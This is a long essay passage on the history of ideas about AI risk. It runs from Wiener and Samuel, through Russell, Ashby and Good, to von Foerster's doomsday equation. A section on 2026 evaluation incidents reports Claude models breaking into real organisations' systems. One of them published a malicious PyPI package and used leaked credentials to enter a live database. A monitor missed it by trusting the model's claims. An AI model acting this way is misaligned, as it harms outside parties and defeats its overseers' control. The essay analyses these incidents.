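Samuel also concedes Wiener's main point when he writes "as specified in advance", because Wiener's complaint was that people may specify one thing and intend another. The father in Jacobs's story specified £200, and in Samuel's terms the son's death was a subsidiary intention derived from that request.

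Samuel's argument was stronger on the question of whether machines have a will. Wiener's references to slaves and the "dominance of the machine" could lead readers to imagine machines that want power for themselves, and Samuel gave a good reason to doubt that the computers of 1960 wanted anything. But the dangers in Wiener's examples of the bottle factory and the war game don't depend on a machine wanting power, so Samuel's argument doesn't refute them.

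Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in draft comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had contributed so much to progress, and he accused those who agreed with Wiener of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

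Twenty years without a disaster of the kind Wiener described are evidence mainly about the machines of that period. Samuel himself noted that computers had already taken over work Wiener had thought beyond them, and that such progress would have alarmed Wiener further. The complaint about man's failings is more convincing. If a machine does harm by following instructions, somebody gave those instructions, and blaming the machine lets that person escape responsibility.

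### Later changes in *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener agreed about blame. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), his short book on cybernetics and religion, he condemned "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because a machine can take responsibility for a dangerous decision off their hands. He also addressed the objection that a designer has built in everything a learning machine does, though he didn't attribute it to Samuel. He wrote that this is true in one sense, but that a designer who had foreseen all the machine's habits would easily beat it. He was more careful about the evidence than in 1960, adding that Samuel was no expert at checkers and had beaten his program again after a little more instruction and practice.

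The main advance on the article is an account of when a badly chosen wish becomes dangerous. People usually pursue a goal in stages, and at each stage they can compare what they have with what they expected and turn back. Here, Wiener wrote, "the feedback goes through us". If engineers build the whole loop into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the owner loses those chances to turn back. The designer must then foresee all the steps, whereas someone doing the job by hand can look a little way ahead, act, and look again. Wiener said that he would hate to take the first ride in a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

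Wiener considered failsafe devices necessary but not sufficient. Such a device makes a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. This works against a danger that someone has recognized, but it has very little value against one that nobody has thought of. Wiener also suggested that careless goals had done so little harm in the past because people had lacked the power to carry them out thoroughly.

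Wiener proposed dividing the work between people and machines. A machine can learn alone where success has a clear test, as in checkers, where the winner is never in doubt. Translation has no such test, because even if one machine put an English text into Danish and a second put it back into English, somebody who knows English would still have to judge whether the meaning was the same. Wiener therefore wanted an expert translator to act as critic, teaching the machine through exercises as a schoolteacher would. The machine could also offer several versions of a sentence for the critic to choose from, so that criticism began before the translation was complete. He thought the machine might eventually need only an occasional refresher course, but he still wanted a trusted linguist in the office. He thought the argument applied at least as strongly to medical diagnosis, where he expected a machine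 working without a doctor to cause many deaths.

A correct goal can go out of date, so a machine that kept pursuing its founders' purpose would in time be pursuing the wrong one. A human critic also helps with this problem, which the article had barely touched. Wiener held that each generation has to reconsider what a society tries to keep stable. His example was the old command to be fruitful and multiply, which made sense when many infants died but which he considered dangerous once medicine had improved.

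### The King Midas problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has restated Wiener's premise about goals as the King Midas problem. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and drink turned to gold too. Russell uses the story to criticize what he calls, in *If We Succeed* (2022), the "standard model" of AI. The field has followed this model since its beginnings, with designers building systems to optimize a fixed, known objective. This works well for a board game but less and less well as systems move into ordinary life, where people find it difficult to state their objectives completely and correctly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* goes further and calls the standard model "unworkable as a foundation for further progress".

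An optimizer gives no weight to anything its designers left out of its objective. A route planner that minimizes only travel time will accept any increase in the risk of a crash to save one second. A poor planner may never find a dangerous shortcut, so the omission can stay hidden until the planner improves. The designer can add a term for crashes, but that fixes one omission, and only after someone has noticed it. Wiener made the same complaint about failsafe devices.

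Russell proposes to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Wiener had told people to be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine, but Russell assumes that they will not be. Uncertainty could make a machine defer to people. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first asks an owner who always knows whether the plan is good, and who blocks it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by asking. A machine certain of the +10 would gain nothing by asking, and any chance that the owner would refuse by mistake would be a reason not to ask.

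Now suppose that the owner judges correctly only a fraction p of the time. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10p − 0.4 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 4,

which is more than 2 only if p is above 0.6. An owner who understands the plan too poorly to do better than that is not worth consulting, by the machine's own calculation. Uncertainty therefore doesn't remove Wiener's other requirement, that people have good information while they can still use it.

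### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found four incidents that bear on these premises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that versions of its Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Its instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

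The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a software package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To register there it needed an email address, so it first looked for a phone number, then for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

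These cases support Wiener's premise that a machine serves the goal it was given. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond finding the flag, and each kept looking for it in places the testers had not meant to include. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

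Yet the Mythos 5 case differs from the story of the paw, which grants a wish without regard for what the father would mind. Early in its run, the model wrote in its reasoning that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that everything was simulated. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the testers had misinformed the models. By September, further experiments had changed this view. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behavior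 to biased reasoning and recklessness.

Supplying the missing instruction was also not enough. Researchers replayed parts of the run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Wiener advised making sure of the purpose before starting the machine, but here a correct statement of the purpose became much less effective within a few steps.

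The evidence on human control also supports Wiener, though speed was not the main problem. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which was plenty of time for an attentive person to intervene, but nobody was watching closely enough. One incident in January was not discovered until August, a longer delay than the bottle maker's six months. Automatic monitoring could have shortened that delay, but it can also fail. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's statements that the surroundings were simulated. With those statements removed, it flagged about half. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives more general support to the premise that control needs timely and accurate information.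 It found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

The incidents provide little evidence about whether machines exceed their designers. The models mostly got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the damage came from persistence and poor judgment. The incidents also do not support the comparison with slaves, since none of the models tried to hide its actions or gain power over anyone. One model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, although it carried on in most replays. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

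Samuel's position looks weaker after these incidents than it did in 1960. He could at least point to the rules by which his program changed its weights. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause. Nobody had specified the habit in advance, but the company found that one of its own decisions had probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

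## From amplified intelligence to an intelligence explosion

Samuel's claim that a machine puts out only what people have put in was already familiar in 1960. Ashby had answered it in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where he argued that people of ordinary intelligence could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human being. In 1965 I. J. Good added that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

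### Ashby's amplifier

Ashby thought that people had built a civilization they no longer understood. He saw little point in looking for a genius to run it, because intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. The Romans had faced a similar limit on muscle power. They might have bred stronger slaves, but the real advance came when Watt turned to steam. A modern worker's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but he may have a thousand horsepower at his command. Ashby wrote that an amplifier that multiplied intelligence by the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. An IQ that high has no meaning, since the score only ranks a person against other people, but he took the comparison with steam power seriously.

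To amplify intelligence, Ashby had to say what it consists of, and his answer was selection. Producing ideas is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary choices are enough to spell it. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn of a colliding molecule counts as one such choice, a cubic centimeter of air produces the equation over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write it, but would just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2 until they learned enough mathematics to reject it.

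Ashby used an analogy to answer the possible objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. A medieval engineer, he replied, could have argued just as confidently that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shoveling coal. His muscles supply the energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal drives the wheels. Neither stage creates energy, but the coal releases far more than the stoker spends lifting it.

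Selection can work in two stages as well. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. Ashby also imagined wanting a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection between two possibilities, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

The other 14.6 bits come from the directory, whose compilers had already matched each name with a number. The example still answers the critic, since Ashby could choose Green without knowing the number, but it suggests that an amplifier needs a source of information, as the stoker's engine needs coal. Ashby had made a similar point in an earlier paper on mechanical chess players. According to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, an introduction to a later reprint of his work, he held that a machine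 can show more design than its designer put in if it learns from experience, and that its true designer is then the human designer together with the environment.

Ashby's method for making a machine select was to let it settle into a stable state. Engineers connect a system X, which has the problem, to a selector S. The pair can settle only in a state where both parts settle, so either part can keep the other from settling. The engineers build S to settle only when X has the property they want, and to send X random disturbances until then. The homeostat worked this way, and the property it had to reach was that all four of its magnets were centered. Ashby hoped to use the same method on a national economy, which would have to reach a state with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family.

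He proved that if such a system settles, it settles in a state with the desired property, but he did not prove that it will ever settle. If X is the real economy, people have to live through every arrangement the machine rejects. Wiener's complaint about colorful imitations of a purpose also applies to the three conditions, since a police state with forced labor might satisfy them all.

### How long a search takes

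A machine that tries possibilities at random may take far too long, and Ashby devoted the second half of his essay to this objection. He imagined a chessboard with ten white and ten black men, each with about six possible moves, and a machine looking for the best next two moves on each side. He counted about 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step. A machine that tried a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years to search all four steps.

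This is a strange mistake for someone so interested in mechanical chess. The count assumes that all ten men move at once, but a player moves only one. That leaves 60 choices at each step and 60⁴, or about 13 million, over four steps, which the machine could try in 13 seconds. The difficulty is still real, because ten steps would take the same machine about 19,000 years.

Ashby pointed out that trying everything is only the worst case. One way to save time is to search in a model, as Le Verrier and Adams did when they found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper. A search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Another way is to use continuity. If a small change in a design makes only a small change in its performance, an engineer can keep making changes that improve it without testing every design. Engineers now train neural networks in much the same way, repeatedly adjusting the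 weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Search time falls most when a problem divides into parts. Suppose a solution has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination at one a second would take a number of years with almost 2,000 digits, and a machine a million million times as fast would remove only 12 of those digits. But if the machine could check each component separately, it would need at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one a second.

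The theoretical minimum is lower still. If every test rules out half of the remaining candidates, finding one among N takes log₂ N tests, or about 6,644 in this example. Ashby had reasons to think that social and economic problems often divide into parts, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. He claimed only that the exponential worst case was not enough to discredit his method.

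### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of what follows is a theory of how groups of nerve cells store meaning. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one short paragraph, and it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
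2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

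Good's definition makes the argument look easier than it is, because it compares the machine with any one person, while designing a computer takes many people. A machine might outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of an industry with thousands of engineers and decades of accumulated knowledge. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap.

Good knew a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

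Later writers often leave out the proviso about docility, as Good did when he repeated the claim about the last invention in his conclusions. The proviso is odd because people would have to rely on the machine to explain how to control it, yet they want control because they may not be able to trust it. A docile machine could give useful advice about its successors, but Good offered no way to distinguish it from a machine that was only pretending to be docile, whose advice would be worthless.

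Good gave little support for his opening claim about survival. He thought ultraintelligent machines might solve the social problems they would create, as well as those created by "microbes and men", and so give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he did not estimate humanity's chances without the machines, and he acknowledged that they might make the human race redundant.

Good's estimate of the machine's value has the same gap. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £10¹⁷. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, on building one. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to break even. But Good also wrote that the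 machine's value could be positive or negative. If success had a 60% chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40% chance of costing one, its expected value would be 0.2 megakeynes. With the percentages reversed, it would be minus 0.2, and a greater chance of success would lower the project's expected value.

Good thought someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He was more accurate about its design, expecting a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once, that would learn ordinary language from experience through positive and negative reinforcement.

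### What Good owed to Ashby

Good and Ashby both belonged to the Ratio Club, so Good had many chances to hear Ashby's ideas. But he cited Ashby only once in 1965, and on a different subject. He credited *Design for a Brain* with the view that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections and enough possible states. Good added that size could make up for poor design, so a carelessly designed machine of 10¹³ components might do as well as a well-designed one of 10⁹.

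Good cites only his own work for the intelligence explosion, starting with a 1951 book review. Ashby's essay on the amplifier came five years later, so if the review already contained the idea, Good did not get it from that essay. He may have discussed it with Ashby over dinner, but he may also have discussed it with Turing, his wartime colleague. Good's documented debt is therefore to Ashby's thinking about networks. Their ideas about self-improvement were similar and they had an opportunity to discuss them, but there is no firmer evidence that Ashby influenced Good on this point.

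Ashby told his readers to distinguish the designer's problem of how to build the machine from the problem the machine has to solve. In Good's argument, by contrast, the machine's problem is itself how to build a better machine. Ashby's amplifier multiplies its designer's power of selection once, say by ten. If each machine designed a successor ten times as selective as itself, three more generations would multiply that power by another thousand.

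### The disputed premise

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has since objected to the idea of self-amplification, but even those who accept it need a premise about the size of each improvement. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument in a way that makes this need clear. In his version, there will be AI as intelligent as people; if so, there will be AI more intelligent than any person; and if so, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that no "defeaters" intervene, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

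Chalmers reasoned that a machine more intelligent than its designers is also better at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any its designers could produce, and so more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor, but this shows only that each machine can improve on the last. To conclude that these improvements lead to an intelligence explosion, Chalmers also needed to assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis.

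If every machine were 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 50 generations the latest machine would be about 117 times as intelligent as the first, assuming intelligence can be measured on such a scale. If each improvement were instead half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but he didn't distinguish between these two cases.

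Ashby's later paper "What is an Intelligent Machine?" bears on which case is more likely. As *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* summarizes it, he thought that people overrated the brain by comparing it with computers on everyday tasks, for which evolution and decades of learning had prepared it. In his view, intelligence in both brains and machines is selection in pursuit of a goal, and the same laws of information, including the law of requisite variety, limit them all, even the brain of a genius.

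Good's conclusion can still hold under Ashby's limit, because a limit that applies to everything may be far above what the human brain can do. A machine could take in more information than a person and use it better. But Ashby's view rules out improvement by thought alone, without the necessary information. Picking the best of a million equally promising designs takes about 20 bits of information. If the machine's only evidence comes from pass-or-fail tests, it needs at least about 20 of them. A more intelligent machine might need fewer tests if it can use information it already has, but the necessary information must still come from somewhere. Ashby's limit therefore bounds an intelligence explosion, and may slow it considerably where tests are slow or expensive.

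### AI systems doing AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

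These results support Good's premise that machines can design machines, at least in part. But the speedup they imply is modest. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks done one after another, and agents finish 46% of them instantly. People still have to do the other 54%, so the project goes only 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require agents to do 90% of the work. On this simple model, most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

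The speed of progress is more direct evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) drew on a November 2026 investigation of the company by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Chalmers's proportionality thesis raises the question of whether it will compound.

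The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. On a combined index of benchmark scores, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company showed a second doubling. Both may have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the speedup is weak evidence about whether AI is improving itself. The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and one year is a short time to look for compounding.

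METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the additional computing power that a company with faster researchers would want for its experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

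In the model, if AI doubles research labor while computing power stays fixed, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). Ten times the labor makes it only about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, but the model rests on an idea close to Ashby's, that researchers supply ideas and need computers to find out which ones work.

Other evidence makes it easier to believe in an explosion driven by software alone, with no new chips. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had estimated. But Kaplan also says computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so finding better algorithms may depend on running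 a great many experiments.

Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) invents a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Companies that measure progress while adding computers could therefore attribute gains to software that would disappear if the hardware stopped growing. Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

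AI already helps to build better AI, which is a positive feedback loop, but nobody has yet shown that the gains persist from one round to the next when computing power is fixed. AI companies usually use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems building their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that a full version of it might increase the risk of people losing control. Good had expected the machine to tell people how to control it, but Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking both how much of the research AI agents do and how well people oversee them.

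## The meanings of “singularity” and von Foerster's growth equation

"The singularity" can mean Good's intelligence explosion, a date at which a growth equation reaches infinity, or a limit past which nobody can predict the future. A writer can believe in one of these without the others, and each needs different evidence. The best-known growth equation of this kind came from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster in 1960. It was unusually easy to test because it reached infinity on a specific date, Friday, 13 November 2026.

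### Infinity, unpredictability and machine intelligence

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often by becoming infinite. The function 1/(10 − t) equals 1 when t is 9 and 100 when t is 9.99, and it has no value when t is 10. A population that followed this curve would become infinite on a definite date. No real population can do that, so the formula must fail by then, if not earlier, and it does not show what will happen instead.

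The idea of a limit to prediction goes back to John von Neumann, as reported by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. This is a secondhand report of one remark, and it mentions neither an equation nor intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so the phrase may have been a mathematicians' joke about unpredictability. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in Fortune in 1955, von Neumann himself worried that technology had outgrown its environment, which had become "both undersized and underorganized".

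At a NASA symposium in 1993, Vernor Vinge combined von Neumann's remark with Good's argument. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In his account, the intelligence explosion causes the unpredictability, because people cannot foresee what much more intelligent minds will do.

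That is only partly true. Samuel could not foresee his checkers program's moves, but he could reasonably expect it to beat him. Someone who knows a superior machine's goal may be able to predict the result without predicting the steps. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty-year period ended in 2023, and 2030 is about four years away.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he sets the date of the singularity at 2045. His main curves show exponential growth, especially in the computing power that a dollar buys. He explains this growth by positive feedback, since engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. But exponential growth never becomes infinite. A quantity that doubles every year is still finite after a thousand years, when it has multiplied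 by a number with 302 digits. Kurzweil also argues that the rate of exponential growth increases exponentially, but even a curve such as 2^(2^t) has a finite value at every date. He acknowledges that growth will remain finite, but expects it to look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a different calculation. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so 10¹⁰ people perform about 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent 10¹² dollars a year on computers, it would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year. Kurzweil considered this change profound enough to call the singularity. However, the curve has no special feature in 2045, and a threshold of a million times human capacity would have put the singularity ten doublings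 earlier. The calculation also equates computing power with intelligence.

### A population that forms coalitions

Von Foerster's equation really does become infinite. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a population in paradise, with unlimited food and no enemies. If N is the population and a is the birth rate minus the death rate, then

dN/dt = aN.

If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Researchers who study real populations usually assume that a falls as N rises, because more animals compete for the same food and attract more predators. This negative feedback from crowding makes the population level off, roughly as experimenters had observed with fruit flies in milk bottles.

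Von Foerster and his two colleagues, all from the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, suspected that people were different because they can communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate play something close to a zero-sum game, in which one gains what another loses. Communication may allow them to form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so it can protect its members better and improve their living conditions. In that case a rises with N. As evidence, the three cited the growth of cities and of mass communication.

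They assumed a modest version of this effect, a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. Then

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t),

where t₀ comes from the constant of integration. At t₀ the right side is zero, which is possible only if N is infinite. Solving for N gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

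Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. When k is 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that 16, and then 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years. For any positive k, the population becomes infinite at a finite date, because growth per person rises with the population. The 1960 article calls t₀ "doomsday" and, in passing, a "singularity".

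### The fit and what happened to it

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958. They threw out any that seemed merely to repeat another, and they left 1958 itself out of the calculation. The method of least squares then gave

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%, which is impressive for three constants and two thousand years.

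In 1958 there were 68.87 years left, and 68.87^0.990 is about 66, so the formula predicts a population of 1.79 × 10¹¹ / 66, or 2.7 billion. The table compares this and later predictions with real figures. The real figure for 1966 comes from *‘Doomsday’* (The Press, 1966), and the one for 2023 comes from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The others are rounded UN estimates.

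| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 68.87 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1966 | 60.87 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 1994 | 32.87 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2016 | 10.87 | 17 | 7.5 |
| 2023 | 3.87 | 47 | 8.1 |

The forecast did very well for more than three decades. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn wrongly predicted that events would prove it unreliable in record time. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

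The agreement in 1994 was partly luck. The formula makes the population grow by 0.99/(t₀ − t) a year, which is about 1.6% in 1965 and 3% in 1994. Real growth was a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994, so the population first rose above the curve and then the curve caught up. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the failure coming decades earlier. By 2002 the formula required world population to grow by 4% a year, about as fast as Kenya's did at its peak. By the middle of 2025 it required the population to double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Demographers had pointed out this absurdity soon after the article appeared.

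### What a good fit shows

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that their forecast was fairly safe because it extended the data by only 4%, measured as a share of the time since the year 0. But over that 4%, the curve rises from 2.7 billion people to infinity, so nearly all the growth it predicts lies beyond the data.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Old population estimates hardly constrain the date, though these calculations make it look as if it had been evident all along. The year 1000, for example, is 1,027 years before a doomsday in 2027 and 1,100 years before one in 2100. The difference is about 7%, no larger than the typical deviation in the fit, and a slightly different K would compensate for it. Only the modern estimates help much in choosing between the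 two dates.

A later date can also fit the data if k is larger. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration that lets readers change the constants, gives a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonably good fit. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 to data up to 2000. All three matched the data decently, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The margin of 5.5 years in the 1960 article therefore describes how closely the data fix the date, assuming the formula is right.

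The good fit is some evidence for the idea behind the equation. Growth per person rose with population for a long time, which a model with a constant growth rate or a fixed food supply cannot explain. But we can't tell from the fit why it rose. Coalitions, technology or fossil fuels might have caused the rise, and each would stop raising growth under different conditions. Von Foerster and colleagues knew that extrapolation could give absurd results, since they also ran the formula backward. It gives a plausible-sounding 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

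### The joke and the "peoplo-stat"

The exact day was a joke. The decimal 2026.87 covers about four days in mid-November, including the 13th, but the stated margin ran from May 2021 to May 2032. According to a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the middle of that span for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th. It was also his birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

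It is harder to say how much else was a joke. The article's most famous line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a historian's account based on von Foerster's papers, reports that von Foerster and his coauthors first planned to have humanity "choke". Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He wrote a withering reply to a critical letter, then had to revise the reply in a hurry when the letter turned out to be a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with him. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that forecasting from a fixed model was hopeless, and that people should limit population growth before the planet did.

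Rocha's reading fits the article's subtitle, which predicts an infinite population only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". It also fits the last part of the article, which proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. If coalitions create positive feedback, a society that communicates well enough to form them can also supply negative feedback before famine does. Von Foerster and colleagues thought the level mattered less than finding a way to hold it constant. A constant population required births to equal deaths. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to an average of a little more than two children per family.

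They did not work out how to do this, but listed other people's suggestions, such as heavy taxes on larger families, and regretted that emigrants to space could not have a permit to return. MacEachern points out that the article leaves open whether a peoplo-stat would work through birth control or coercion. It would also be awkward to engineer, because a population with many young adults keeps growing for decades after families shrink. A controller that looked only at total population would keep cutting births for too long and overshoot, like the badly designed thermostat Wiener warned about.

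One reader, a pregnant housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, with two teenage daughters, had a simpler proposal. She wrote to von Foerster in November 1960 that women had no real choice about how many children to bear, and that overpopulation would soon cease to be a problem if the law and their doctors let them choose. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

### The state of the world on 13 November 2026

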